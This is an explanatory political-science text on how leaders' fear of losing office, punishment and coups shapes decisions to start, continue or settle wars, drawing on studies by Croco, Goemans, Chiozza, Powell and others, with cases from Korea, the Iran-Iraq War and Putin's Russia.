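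Croco found that domestic audiences punish a leader for losing a war only if that leader was responsible for the war. This helps explain why forward-looking supporters would punish a defeat that has already happened, which is a puzzle for selectorate theory. If supporters are trying to learn about their leader's judgement, losing a war that someone else started is weak evidence of poor judgement. If they want to deter future leaders from reckless wars, they gain nothing by removing a leader who didn't start one.

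Blame also affects whether leaders settle or keep fighting. A leader who inherited a losing war can settle and say that the predecessor's mistake left no alternative. Dwight Eisenhower accepted a draw in Korea six months after taking over from Harry Truman, and voters re-elected him by a wide margin. A culpable leader who settles on bad terms has to answer for both the war and the settlement, and so may gamble for resurrection during the war, rather than at its start, by fighting on in the hope of a better outcome.

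Croco's *Understanding Leader Behavior* describes a data set of 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders, in which culpable leaders were more likely than others to achieve favourable outcomes. After controlling for military strength, the enemy's aims and several other factors, Croco found that culpable leaders' odds of fighting on in any given month, rather than settling for a loss or a draw, were about 1.9 times those of other leaders. Their odds of winning rather than settling were about 2.6 times as high. The estimate for fighting on is less certain, since it is significant only at the 10% level.

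These results might instead arise because countries bring in outsiders when a war is already going badly, so that the outsiders' poor results reflect the situation they inherited. Croco checked this with 96 cases and found that neither recent battlefield performance nor the removal of the previous leader over the war predicted whether a new leader was culpable. With so few cases, though, the test could have missed a fairly large effect.

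Culpable leaders often stay in office until the war ends. Croco's figures on losing leaders include 103 who had been in office since their war began, and their countries replaced only 21 of them during the war. The other 82 may have been punished afterwards, but they stayed in charge throughout the war and could decide how long to keep fighting.

The division between culpable and other leaders doesn't always fit. Nixon could have blamed his predecessor, but he fought on in Vietnam for four more years. Croco's *Peace at What Price?* relates the argument to the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Joe Biden hadn't started the war in Afghanistan, but his approval rating later fell sharply during the chaotic withdrawal of August 2021. Rising Covid cases and prices probably contributed, but voters seem able to blame a leader for how a war ends as well as for how it began.

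### Which autocrats are vulnerable?

Croco and Jessica Weeks considered both blame and domestic institutions in *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016), which used a hazard model of wartime leaders since 1945. They argued that autocracies differ greatly in how easily insiders can remove the ruler. A junta or a party committee may be able to vote out its chairman, while a personal dictator may have left nobody able to do so. Tenure depended on the war's outcome for culpable autocrats who were vulnerable to removal, but not for less vulnerable autocrats, culpable or not.

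This helps explain why Galtieri lost office after defeat and Saddam kept it. Galtieri was one member of a junta and had been president for only six months, and his fellow officers could replace him. Saddam had spent years removing anyone who might organise against him. Selectorate theory also implies that a junta is less secure than a one-party ruler. An average of 2.3 for all autocrats could therefore combine a much larger effect in some regimes with almost none in others.

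Croco and Weeks disagree with Debs and Goemans about democracies, finding that the tenure of culpable elected leaders is also sensitive to war outcomes. The two results may be compatible. If defeat doubled the hazard of losing office for culpable leaders but left it unchanged for others, and the two groups were equally large, the average effect would be a 50% increase, which is hard to detect in a handful of cases. Croco and Weeks also studied only wartime leaders, so their results can show that winners stay in office longer than losers, but not whether this is because victory lengthens tenure or because defeat shortens it.

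In a democracy, the opposition's record on the war may matter as much as the leader's. Philip Arena argued in *Success Breeds Success?* (2008) that the outcome of a war should affect the next election mainly when the opposition had opposed the war. Voters who are angry about a defeat need another party to vote for, and a party that voted for the war can't easily win them over. By 2005 the Iraq War was going badly for Tony Blair's government, but the Conservatives had supported the war too. Labour lost many seats in that year's election but still won. The Liberal Democrats, who had opposed the invasion, gained ten seats but were too small to form a government.

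If Arena is right, an elected leader can somewhat reduce the risk of losing office after a defeat by winning the opposition's support before attacking. The Israeli governments that Reiter studied all had such support, so they may have had less to fear if they chose badly. The opposition has reason to be wary of opposing a war that looks easy, because opposing a successful war would hurt it politically.

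### Putin since 2022

Vladimir Putin ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so he is fully culpable for it. His army failed to take Kyiv, and the war has lasted far longer than his government planned. Nearly five years later, he is still president. Lenta.ru's *Стал известен рейтинг Путина среди россиян* (2026) reports that 72% of respondents approved of his work in an early December 2026 poll by the Public Opinion Foundation, a Russian polling organisation. Vajdaság MA's *Oroszországi felmérés* (2026) reports 71% approval from the state pollster VTsIOM.

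Putin's standing has fluctuated during the war. In July 2026, The Moscow Times' *Putin's Job Approval Rating Sees Sharpest Weekly Drop Since Ukraine Invasion* (2026) reported that his approval rating in VTsIOM's polling had fallen at its fastest weekly pace since the invasion. By November opinion had recovered somewhat. In Levada Center's *Рейтинги ноября 2026 года* (2026), more than half of respondents thought the country was going in the right direction, and some of them cited military successes. A quarter thought it was on the wrong path, citing reasons that included higher prices, higher taxes and the drawn-out fighting.

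These polls are poor evidence of Putin's risk of losing office. Russians can go to prison for criticising the war, so some will hide their views from pollsters. More importantly, his winning coalition is a much smaller group of officials, security chiefs and businessmen, and no survey covers them. High approval probably does make it harder for insiders to remove him, since they would have to justify it to a public that says it likes him.

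The most serious challenge so far came from outside that group. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Wagner mercenaries had done some of the heaviest fighting, sent his men towards Moscow to demand the removal of the military leadership, then called them back within a day. In *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, Sudduth (2020) argues that people outside the ruling coalition who do the fighting want to remove a leader who mismanages it. Insiders hesitate because they look culpable too, having shared in the decision to fight, and whoever takes over would inherit the blame. The argument is about civil wars, but Russian insiders who publicly endorsed the invasion are in much the same position.

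Putin hasn't conceded defeat, so his survival in office doesn't settle the argument about what defeat does to leaders. Selectorate theory can explain his survival by his supporters' loyalty, and Croco and Weeks can explain it by his control over anyone who might remove him. On either account he could probably accept a disappointing peace and stay in office, so his refusal would have to come from his aims in Ukraine or from hope of a better deal. If he resembles the average autocrat in Debs and Goemans's estimates, however, admitting defeat would more than double his risk of removal, which gives him a personal reason to keep fighting. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true while the war continues. Better evidence would come from what he does if his army can no longer hold its ground, and from how the people around him react to a settlement they regard as a defeat.

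## Does fear of exile, prison or death make leaders fight?

Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands in November 1918 and never returned to Germany. Nicholas II of Russia abdicated in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks shot him and his family the following year. Herbert Asquith also lost office during the First World War, but he remained a member of the British Parliament. A study of who loses office would count all three men the same way, even though only Asquith had little to fear from losing it.

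In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) uses such differences to explain why the First World War lasted so long. He starts from the premise that two sides normally fight until they have learned enough about each other's strength to agree on the probable outcome. A government that learns it is losing should therefore lower its demands, but German and Russian leaders realised they were losing and kept fighting. In a later article, *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) reports that the leaders' overall risk of losing office couldn't explain this, but what they expected to happen to them afterwards could.

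The argument depends on the difference between a moderate defeat and a disastrous one. A dictator with an effective police force can often survive a moderate defeat. An elected leader may lose office after one but can usually retire safely. Leaders of mixed regimes, which keep much of the population out of power but cannot fully repress it, are in the most danger. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, found that only these leaders were likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death after either kind of defeat.

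Suppose a leader values staying in office at 1, safe retirement at 0 and punishment at −1. The war is going badly, and fighting on has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the leader in office and otherwise ends in disaster. The leader also cares somewhat about the extra deaths from fighting on, which count as a loss of 0.15.

| | Settle for a moderate defeat | Fight on |
|---|---|---|
| Elected leader, who would retire safely after any defeat | 0 | 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 |
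| Leader of a mixed regime, punished after any defeat | −1 | 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.15 = −0.95 |
| Dictator, punished only after a disaster | 1 | 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.15 = −0.95 |

Only the leader of the mixed regime fights on, gambling for resurrection. The elected leader is just as certain to lose office but settles, so the certainty of losing office isn't enough to explain the gamble here. The threat of punishment doubles what the mixed regime's leader can gain by gambling.

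Germany's decision in January 1917 to sink merchant ships without warning looks like a gamble of this kind. The navy promised to force Britain out of the war within months, but the campaign carried a high risk of war with the United States, which followed in April.

Goemans also found that wars with losing mixed regimes lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides, as the theory predicts. The German case supports the theory less clearly than the table does, because German commanders had some real hope of winning in the west in the spring of 1918, after Russia left the war. Russia's Provisional Government is harder for theories based on blame to explain. It hadn't started the war, so by Croco's reasoning it could have settled and blamed the tsar, yet it launched a new offensive in the summer of 1917. Fear of what would follow a defeat might explain that decision, but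 so might loyalty to Russia's allies.

### What happens to leaders after they leave

Across 1,823 exits from office in the Archigos dataset, 41% of autocrats suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 7% of democratic leaders.

How a leader leaves office matters even more. In Goemans's 2008 article, about 8% of leaders who left under their country's normal rules suffered one of these punishments, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly, mostly through coups and other uses of force. People who seize power have a strong reason to stop the previous ruler from taking it back. If punishment depended only on how leaders left, the 41% punishment rate for autocrats would imply that they left irregularly a little under half the time, and the 7% rate for democratic leaders would imply that they almost never did.

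These figures describe leaders who left office, whereas the theory is about what leaders in office expect. The two can differ because rulers who expect punishment try harder to stay. Suppose that half of all dictators would go to prison after losing power and half would retire safely. If the first group keep their risk of removal to 10% a year while the second group accept 20%, only a third of the exits will end in prison. The observed rate would then understate how many dictators fear prison. It could also overstate that number if some rulers did not foresee their punishment.

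Recent prosecutions of former leaders in democracies could weaken the contrast with autocracies, but most wouldn't count toward the 7% figure, even if the data ran to the present, because of the one-year limit. Nicolas Sarkozy entered a French prison in 2025, 13 years after leaving office. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Jair Bolsonaro almost three years after his term ended, and Donald Trump had been out of office for two years when a New York grand jury first indicted him. Others would count. South Korea jailed Park Geun-hye three weeks after its Constitutional Court removed her in 2017, and Yoon Suk Yeol was back in custody about three months after the same court removed him in 2025. In Peru, police arrested Pedro Castillo on the day Congress voted him out in 2022.

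A longer window would raise the rate for autocrats as well. Augusto Pinochet, for example, gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990, and British police arrested him in London eight years later. Even if the rate for democratic leaders doubled to 14%, it would still be about a third of the rate for autocrats.

Prosecutions change the incentives of some leaders. Leaders are often protected from trial while in office, as the president is in France, so one who expects charges has more to lose by leaving. Benjamin Netanyahu's corruption trial began in 2020 while he was prime minister of Israel, and his critics later accused him of prolonging the war in Gaza to stay in power, which he denied. Fear of prison alone would not support the accusation, because continuing the war must also have improved his chance of keeping office.

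### How private stakes can prevent a settlement

Debs and Goemans built a model in which both conditions matter at the start of a war. Two countries divide a pie of size 1, as in the bargaining model, but each country's decisions are made by a leader who cares about the country's share and about staying in office.

A version simpler than theirs is enough to show the logic. Let x be country A's share of the pie and V the private stakes of its leader, meaning how much better life is in office than out of it. After an even split, the leader has a chance s of staying in power. A larger share improves that chance at a rate k, which measures how sensitive the leader's survival is to the outcome. A settlement is then worth

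x + V[s + k(x − ½)].

In a war with even odds that costs each country c, the leader can expect

½ − c + V(s + d),

where d is the difference between the leader's average chance of survival in a war and the chance after an even split. The leader will accept a settlement only if

x ≥ ½ + (Vd − c)/(1 + kV).

If war offers the same average chance of survival as an even split, d is zero. Higher stakes or greater sensitivity then raise the smallest share the leader would accept, but never above half. With a war cost of 0.1, a leader with no private stakes would accept as little as 0.40 of the pie, while a leader with stakes of 10 and a sensitivity of 1/5 would accept no less than about 0.47. Two such leaders could still split the pie evenly, however much they feared losing office.

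Bargaining can break down when war offers a leader better odds of survival than a fair settlement does. Suppose that d is 0.06 for A's leader, so fighting adds six percentage points to the chance of staying in power. With stakes of 10 and a sensitivity of 1/5, A's leader now needs

½ + (0.6 − 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.67.

If B's leader has no private stakes, B will give up at most 0.60, so no settlement satisfies both. With stakes of 1 instead of 10, the same six points would not prevent a settlement, because A's leader would accept about 0.47.

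Debs and Goemans get similar figures from their fuller model. When both leaders have low stakes, an even split leaves each 0.038 better off than war, so they settle. When leader A's stakes rise to 10 and the sensitivity rises to 1/5, A needs about 0.66 of the pie, but leader B will concede at most about 0.60, so they fight.

B's leader in this example doesn't want war and could retire comfortably, so one leader with high stakes is enough for war to break out. This could be why democracies fight autocracies but rarely fight each other, since two elected leaders with low stakes would have a wide range of deals that both could accept.

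Whether an even war, in which victory and defeat are equally likely, improves a leader's chance of staying in office depends on how safe he was to begin with. Debs and Goemans's estimates of how war outcomes affect autocrats imply that a dictator with a 10% yearly risk of removal has about the same chance of lasting three years whether he stays at peace or fights an even war. For a dictator with a 22% yearly risk, the chance is about 47% in peace and 54% on average in war. Victory would make him almost completely safe, while defeat could at most take away the 47% chance he already had. Since these estimates compare war with peace in general, a leader who had just made an unpopular concession might gain more from fighting.

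The same arithmetic applies to an elected leader who fears prosecution. The threat of prison raises V, but if the outcome of a war has little effect on who wins the next election, d stays close to zero and the leader has no additional reason to fight. The prosecutions of former leaders therefore weaken one of the two reasons Debs and Goemans give for the peacefulness of democracies, but not the other.

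Other countries could in principle prevent some wars by offering a frightened ruler a safe retirement. If a guarantee of comfortable exile cut A's stakes from 10 to 5, the leader would need only 0.60 of the pie, and a deal would just be possible. But such guarantees are hard to believe. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and moved to Nigeria under its protection. Less than three years later, Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and an international court eventually sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

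### Do military rulers fight more than civilian ones?

A theory about what happens to leaders after they lose office should explain differences among dictatorships as well as the peace between democracies. The differences among dictatorships are a harder test, because the democratic peace was already known when Debs and Goemans designed their model. They divided autocrats into civilians, military officers and monarchs. Civilian rulers retired more safely than military ones, so under the theory they should have been more willing to settle disputes, and they were involved in wars less often. The difference had a p-value below 0.08, which is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

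Military rulers also differ from civilians in ways that could lead to war even if they had no fear of prison. They have spent their careers preparing to use force and may be more confident than civilians that it works. Officers may also be more likely to take power in countries that already face dangerous neighbours.

Timing is also a problem, because Archigos records a ruler's fate after the ruler has left office, which is often after any war. If military rulers fight more for reasons unrelated to fear, some of them will lose, and their successors may punish them for losing. The data would then show that military rulers have both more wars and worse fates, even though fear caused none of the wars. Researchers could reduce this problem by estimating each ruler's likely fate from what happened to earlier rulers of the same country before the war in question. A new president whose last three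 predecessors died violently has reason to worry, whatever his own foreign policy.

The test also counts wars that another country started. Military governments might therefore appear in more wars because other states attack them, perhaps while they are weak after a coup. Counting only the wars that rulers started would help to show whether military rulers choose war more often.

Monarchs would be a useful third comparison, because a king who falls from power usually loses his family's inheritance too. But too few monarchs have ruled since 1919 to make that comparison. Much of the group comes from a handful of Middle Eastern kingdoms, and their record may have more to do with the region than with monarchy.

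### Does insecurity make leaders peaceful?

Chiozza and Goemans found in 2003 that secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders who were likely to lose office. If fear makes leaders fight, the opposite should be true. Later research depends on what this study left out.

Chiozza and Goemans's data have one entry for each leader in each year, so a country has two entries for a year in which power changed hands. The United States appears twice in 1953, under Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower, and the crisis with Guatemala that year is recorded under Eisenhower. Chiozza and Goemans first predicted each leader's risk of losing office, and each leader's likelihood of starting a crisis, from circumstances such as the type of regime, economic growth and the leader's age. They then used the predicted risk of removal to explain who actually started crises, and the predicted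 likelihood of starting a crisis to explain who lost office. The predictions are meant to separate the effect of the risk of removal on starting crises from the effect of crises on losing office.

Chiozza and Goemans found that the average leader had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in a given year. For democratic leaders the chance was about 0.7%, roughly half that of autocrats, but the gap disappeared once they accounted for the higher risk of losing office in democracies. They concluded that elected leaders start fewer crises because they are less secure in office.

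They also found that leaders became more likely to lose office as a crisis became more likely, which is evidence against the idea that the public rallies around a leader in times of danger. Leaders who ended a war with a victory or a draw were safer afterwards, so gambling on war could have helped some leaders, but those in trouble didn't seem to do it more often.

The method requires a variable that affects a leader's security without directly affecting the decision to start a crisis. Chiozza and Goemans chose the leader's age as one such variable, on the grounds that no theory linked it to starting conflicts. Later research casts doubt on that assumption. Bertoli and colleagues found that countries fought much less after an older candidate won a close election. If old leaders are both more cautious and more likely to leave office, the estimated effect of insecurity will include some of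 the peacefulness that comes from age. The study of leaders since 1875 found that older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Age was only one of several such variables, so the result may hold, but the size of the effect is less certain than it looks.

A more basic limitation is that the analysis treats every way of losing office as the same event and estimates one effect of insecurity for all regime types. It can't show whether a prime minister facing an election and a general facing a revolt respond to danger in opposite ways. Most leaders leave office under normal rules, so the estimated effect will mostly reflect leaders like the prime minister.

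### Elections and forcible removal

In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who expect to leave office through elections or other regular procedures have little to gain from a conflict and much to lose, since they could otherwise retire in peace. Those who expect to be removed by force have little to lose. In the book's statistical chapters, leaders at higher risk of forcible removal were significantly more likely to start conflicts, which supports the second claim.

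This is consistent with the 2003 result. Suppose that four in five insecure leaders fear an election and start crises at half the normal rate, while the rest fear a revolt and start them at twice the normal rate. Insecure leaders as a group will start crises at 0.8 times the normal rate, so insecurity will appear to produce peace in a study that combines the two kinds of leader.

Goemans's 2008 article gives a similar explanation for the poor record of research on diversionary war, the idea that leaders start conflicts abroad to escape trouble at home. Fighting affects a leader's risk of irregular removal but hardly changes the risk of losing office through regular means, so it offers little to a president who is behind in the polls. Studies of American presidents and their approval ratings may therefore have examined the leaders with the least reason to start a diversionary war.

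Chiozza and Goemans used a competing-risks model, which estimates the risks of regular and forcible exit separately. A leader who loses an election drops out of the forcible-exit calculation at that point. The model also accounts for unmeasured factors that make leaders less secure in some countries.

This approach makes the questionable assumption that the two kinds of exit are independent. A president who hears that the army is plotting may resign or call an early election while it is still possible to retire safely. The data will then show a regular exit, although the threat of force caused it. The book's online appendix reports two tests of a related assumption, which holds up for the full set of leaders. But one of the tests fails in 25 of 64 comparisons, nearly all of them within smaller groups such as democracies or rich countries. That test splits the data at random and can give different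 answers each time, so these failures justify caution about the subgroups but don't overturn the main result.

Chiozza and Goemans (2011) write in *Case studies*, their book's chapter on Central America from 1840 to 1918, that they would not claim their statistics show causation. Fear of forcible removal could also lead to war in several ways that the statistics can't separate, and the chapter looks for these in the histories of individual rulers.

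Many Central American rulers in this period had reason to be afraid. Armed exiles often overthrew presidents after gathering in a neighbouring country with its government's help. In 1863 Rafael Carrera of Guatemala invaded El Salvador and drove out its president, Gerardo Barrios. Barrios's successors executed him two years later. In 1907 José Santos Zelaya of Nicaragua went to war with Honduras and helped Honduran exiles overthrow Manuel Bonilla. Zelaya went into exile after a revolt in 1909, and Bonilla regained the Honduran presidency with his own armed expedition.

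A ruler threatened by exiles in a neighbouring country can have good reason to attack it, because defeating the neighbour removes the exiles' base and a friendlier government there may arrest them. Such a war can help the ruler without changing public opinion at home, and the odds of winning needn't be poor. Chiozza and Goemans's theory therefore covers more than gambling for resurrection, in which a leader accepts bad odds because peace looks worse.

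Goemans describes a modern example in Uganda. By 1978 the economy was collapsing and Idi Amin had turned on his vice-president, General Mustafa Adrisi. After Adrisi was hurt in a suspicious car accident, soldiers loyal to him revolted. Amin's forces crushed the revolt, and when the survivors fled into Tanzania, he sent troops after them, starting a war between the two countries. Tanzanian soldiers who later recaptured the area found the bodies of 120 Ugandans where there had been no Tanzanian troops. Their commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left them there to look like battle casualties. Tanzania then invaded Uganda, and Amin fled into exile in April 1979.

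The war gave Amin a chance to kill soldiers who might have overthrown him, a benefit that an unpopular elected leader doesn't get. But cases like this also show why the correlation between forcible removal and war is hard to interpret. When rebels shelter across a border, the hostile neighbour both endangers the ruler and gives him a target. Two governments that are already enemies tend to arm each other's exiles and to fight each other, so the risk of removal and the war may both come from the older quarrel.

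Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing rulers whose enemies have a base abroad with rulers whose only dangerous enemies are in the capital. If rulers fight mainly to destroy the exiles' base, the second group should have no special reason to attack anyone. If rulers fight because war keeps ambitious officers busy at the front, or because they have nothing left to lose, the second group should start wars too.

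## How does the danger of a coup affect decisions for war?

For most dictators, the main danger in the capital comes from their own officers and colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the cases in which authoritarian rulers lost power by unconstitutional means. A ruler needs an army against foreign enemies, but an army needs good weapons, able commanders and units that work well together to win a war, and officers need the same things to seize the capital.

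Coup-proofing means making a coup harder, for example by creating rival armed forces, promoting officers for loyalty and restricting communication between units. Most of these measures also make the army worse at fighting, which could make a ruler more cautious abroad. But a ruler who hasn't taken them may want a foreign dispute to keep the officers busy.

### How rulers protect themselves from their armies

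Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and half succeeded. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined why coups had since become rare in Iraq and Syria, and found that their rulers relied on the same five measures as the rulers of Saudi Arabia.

The first is to give the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and members of the ruler's own tribe or sect. Such groups are rarely big enough to fill an army. To supply 10,000 men in their twenties and thirties, roughly the lower ranks of one division, a community needs more than 70,000 people even if every man of that age serves. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraqis, or some 20,000 people. A large army therefore has to include many people the ruler doesn't trust, and he will tend to promote the loyal ones over the able ones. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and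 the Diversionary Threat of Force*, describes how Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire purged some of his ablest soldiers and promoted men for their enthusiasm for his rule. (This is a different Powell from the one who wrote about commitment problems.)

Rulers also create a second army, with its own heavy weapons and chain of command, and station it near the capital. Its units often fight well individually, but rulers are reluctant to send them to the front. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal, while Syria gave them to its Republican Guards and two divisions in reserve, leaving none for the divisions that made its first assault. Most of Syria's new tanks eventually fought, but in desperate attempts to break through after it had lost the advantage of surprise.

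A third measure is to have several security agencies spy on the army and on each other. In 1973 Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, almost overthrew the government. Iraq then set up overlapping agencies, one of which had enough agents to watch every formation in the army. Under such a system, officers who talk to neighbouring units can look like conspirators, even though they need to talk to those units in battle. Jonathan Powell gives two examples of the harm poor coordination can do. Zaire's air force accidentally bombed its own ground troops shortly before the Shaba war of 1977. Muammar Qaddafi kept rotating his commanders even while Libya was fighting Chad, and his forces never mounted a tactical counterattack.

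The fourth measure, training officers well, should improve an army. Quinlivan argues that it also protects the ruler, because skilled officers understand how much force a coup would need to defeat the second army. They therefore want to involve more units and plan in more detail, which gives the security agencies more chances to discover the plot.

The last is money, which pays for everything else and buys goodwill directly. Syria had less oil revenue than Iraq or Saudi Arabia, so it rewarded key people with import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling. Money spent on loyalty may do little to strengthen an army. According to Jonathan Powell, Saudi Arabia at one time spent more per person on defence than any other country, yet as little as 5% of that spending went on military hardware.

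### Iraq's army in the war with Iran

When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, its Republican Guard was a single large brigade that existed to stop coups, and Saddam kept it out of the invasion. Other Iraqi troops reached the city of Khorramshahr within days but couldn't drive out the Iranian infantry. The Guard and a special forces brigade were then given a hurried course in urban warfare, and Saddam sent them in. They took the city on 24 October. Even then, he sent one Guard unit back to Baghdad to protect the government.

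By March 1987 Saddam and his commanders feared that Iraq might lose a war of attrition, so they decided to build a force that could attack. The Guard grew from seven brigades in 1986 to 28. Saddam's home town of Tikrit couldn't supply that many men, so the government transferred capable officers from the regular army and drafted college students.

Caitlin Talmadge's 2015 book *The Dictator's Army* compares Iraqi performance in the Iran-Iraq War before and after Saddam Hussein eased measures that protected him from a coup. Early in the war, he promoted officers for loyalty, limited realistic training, kept decisions in Baghdad and discouraged units from sharing information. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he relaxed these controls for the Republican Guard and some regular units. In April 1988 they retook the peninsula in less than two days, in a complex operation of the kind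 Iraqi forces had failed at earlier. Comparing the same army at two times avoids many differences that would complicate a comparison of two countries, such as culture and wealth. But by 1988 Iraq was also using poison gas on a larger scale, and eight years of war had exhausted Iran.

Saddam continued to worry about coups. He seems to have kept a Republican Guard division in or near Baghdad throughout the 1991 ground war over Kuwait. Expanding the Guard had helped him at the front but had also made it a potential threat to him. After the war he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the regular one.

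Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt tested the link between coup-proofing and military performance more widely in 2011, using wars between 1967 and 1999. They measured how divided a country's ground forces were by the "effective number" of separate organisations, weighted by size. Two equal forces count as two, but an army with 90% of the soldiers and a guard with 10% count as only about 1.2. The more divided a country's forces were compared with its enemy's, the more soldiers it lost for each enemy casualty. This result fits what happened in Iraq, though some of it may reflect weaknesses that make a country prone to both coups and defeats, such as a corrupt officer corps.

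### Why a divided army could mean peace or war

A ruler whose army is likely to lose has an obvious reason to avoid war. But a foreign dispute could also protect a ruler from a coup by distracting officers from politics, rallying them behind the government, or sending them far from the capital. Vulnerable leaders also divide their forces, and Belkin (2005), in *United We Stand?* and in an article with Evan Schofer the same year, proposed that conflict abroad can help keep the branches apart.

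An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a ruler with an undivided army has a 20% risk of losing power in a coup and a 40% chance of losing any war he fights. Dividing the army cuts the coup risk to 5% but raises the chance of losing a war to 70%. War halves the coup risk whether or not the army is divided. The ruler has a 20% chance of losing power if he is defeated in a border war, and an 80% chance if he is defeated in a war for national survival.

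| Ruler's chance of keeping office | Undivided army | Divided army |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 80% | 95% |
| Border war | 83% | 84% |
| War for national survival | 61% | 43% |

The ruler with the undivided army raises his chance of survival by three percentage points if he starts a border war, because halving his large coup risk helps him more than the danger of defeat hurts him. The ruler with the divided army lowers his chance by 11 points, because he has little coup risk left to reduce and will probably be beaten. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader with private stakes of 10 would have refused every available settlement if war raised his chance of survival by more than four points. A gain of three points would not have prevented a deal, but the gain from a war that cut the coup risk by two-thirds instead of half would have.

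The bottom row suggests why Saddam relaxed his controls only late in the war. In 1980 he expected a limited campaign, but by 1987 a defeat could have brought Iranian troops to Baghdad.

### Do rulers at risk of a coup start more disputes?

Jonathan Powell tested these ideas with data from 1962 to 2000 on pairs of countries that could plausibly fight each other. His basic analysis has 70,313 observations, each recording whether one country started a dispute with another in a given year. Even a threat of force counted as a dispute. He measured coup risk with an index by Belkin and Schofer that combines recent coup attempts, the strength of civil society and how competitive the selection of leaders is.

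Countries with a high coup risk (at the 80th percentile) were 72% more likely to start a dispute than those with a low one (at the 20th). For disputes that led to at least 1,000 battle deaths the increase was 150%, and for violent international crises it was 252%. The larger effect for these more serious conflicts suggests that leaders wanted more than a low-risk distraction.

The table shows how likely a country with a very high coup risk was to start a dispute with a particular other country in a given year, depending on how much coup-proofing it had done.

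| Type of coup-proofing | Little (20th percentile) | A lot (80th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ground forces | 1.1% | 0.32% |
| Size of paramilitary forces relative to the army | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Military spending per soldier, autocracies | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Military spending per soldier, democracies | 0.14% | 1.5% |

The probabilities in the top row imply a fall of 71%, although the article's text says it was over 80%. The first two rows support the prediction that leaders with divided armies have less to gain from a dispute and more to fear from it. Powell attributes the difference between the last two rows to how governments spend the money. Journalists and legislators in a democracy can check that it produces a stronger army, while an autocrat can use it to keep officers content. Few democracies have both a high coup risk and well-funded soldiers, so the tenfold increase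 in the last row probably depends on a small number of countries.

The evidence is weaker for autocracies, where the dilemma should matter most. When Powell analysed them separately, adding coup risk and the number of ground forces to his model didn't significantly improve its fit (p = 0.16). Autocracies with very divided armies avoided disputes, but a high coup risk didn't make autocracies with undivided armies noticeably more likely to start them. The results for spending per soldier were much clearer.

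Powell's estimates also bear on Belkin's idea that divided forces lead to conflict. In the full sample, countries with more separate forces had more disputes when coup risk was low and fewer when it was high. Belkin's theory is about vulnerable leaders, so it implies the reverse. Countries at low risk may have several ground forces for ordinary reasons, such as long borders with hostile neighbours.

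The life-cycle model predicts that autocrats become more willing to fight as they grow more secure, which seems to contradict Powell's main result. But in the same model, a leader who is already likely to lose power can gain from a gamble. The prediction and Powell's result could both hold if very insecure and very secure autocrats start more disputes than those in between.

### Does fighting prevent coups?

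A ruler who fears a coup has reason to start a dispute only if disputes make coups less likely. Using hazard models, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* that coup risk declines during long conflicts between states. They argue that such conflicts block many of the ways elites plan and carry out coups. For instance, officers at the front are far from the capital and from each other, and a coup in the middle of a war might let the enemy win.

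In 2016, Cemal Eren Arbatli and Ekim Arbatli also found that coup attempts were less likely while a country was in a militarised dispute. Most such disputes are brief and fall well short of war, so this result concerns an earlier stage of conflict than Talmadge and Piplani's.

These findings don't contradict Powell's, because his study is about the decision to threaten or attack and the other two are about what happens to the ruler afterwards. Together they suggest that insecure rulers start disputes and that this makes them safer for a while. But the evidence for protection is strongest for long wars, which are expensive and may end in a defeat after which the ruler loses office and perhaps his life.

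Foreign missions can also cause coups. Gambian soldiers overthrew President Dawda Jawara in 1994, and one of their grievances was an intervention in Liberia. The government had sent soldiers there without proper training or equipment and refused to bring home the dead, whose families received less than $50. In Portugal, officers tired of 13 years of fighting in the African colonies overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. That war may not have protected the government as a long war between states does, because the rebels couldn't have invaded Portugal while its army was busy with a coup.

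### Which coalitions produce coups?

Selectorate theory originally emphasised the loyalty of small coalitions, which makes it hard to explain why small groups of insiders overthrow so many dictators. *Coups* (2025) extends the theory to address this, arguing that coups are likely when the winning coalition is close to the size at which its members are worst off, which is small or intermediate.

The $1,000 example from earlier can show why such a size exists. Each dollar spent on public goods was worth two cents to everyone in the country. Suppose the leader can keep any money he doesn't need to hold the coalition together. Members of a larger coalition have a better chance of a place in the next one, so he has to spend more to keep them loyal. If he splits $400 among a coalition of 10, each member gets $40. If he splits $500 among a coalition of 50, each gets only $10. If he spends $900 on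 public goods for a coalition of 500, each gets $18 worth of benefits.

The members of the coalition of 50 are the worst off. Ten of them could seize power, govern without the others and get $40 each, while all 50 would be better off in a system with a coalition of 500. A coup from this position could therefore lead to a narrower dictatorship or to a more open government. Members of the smallest coalitions are still well paid and loyal, as in the original theory.

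Alastair Smith, in *Three Roads to a Coup*, distinguishes three motives, which have different implications for war:

- Elites who fear a revolution may remove the leader to prevent it. A war that rallied the public could reduce this danger.
- Supporters who receive too little may replace the leader with someone who will pay them more. An expensive war makes this more likely unless it brings in plunder. Iraq had heavy debts when it invaded oil-rich Kuwait in 1990.
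- Supporters who receive unusually large rewards may also rebel, because such generosity can mean that the leader is about to purge the coalition, and they want to act first.

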